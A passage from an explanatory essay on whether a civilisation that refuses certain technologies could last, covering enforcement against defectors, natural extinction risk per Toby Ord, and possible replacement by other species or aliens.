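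A single defector could end the arrangement. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution would have to stop others from acquiring very destructive weapons or escaping into space to build a rival civilisation. A world that refused a technological step would also have to stop anyone from taking it. Halting all research would help, because the step would not keep getting easier.

Natural disasters are a slower threat. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the natural risk of extinction or permanent collapse at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation has a 37% chance of lasting a million years and practically no chance of lasting the billion years or more before the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable for complex life. With better technology, people could deflect asteroids, or use nuclear power to survive years of darkness after a huge volcanic eruption. A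 civilisation that had rejected nuclear power or spaceflight would have fewer ways to protect itself.

If the refusers did die out, others might eventually replace them. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilisation if most other mammals survived. If no other species did so, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

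Aliens could also arrive while the refusers were still here, and Finnveden and colleagues consider this the most likely threat to a society that is otherwise stable over billions of years. According to the best models they know of, a meeting is probably billions of years away. A world that had stopped developing technology long before might have no defence against aliens who had kept developing theirs.
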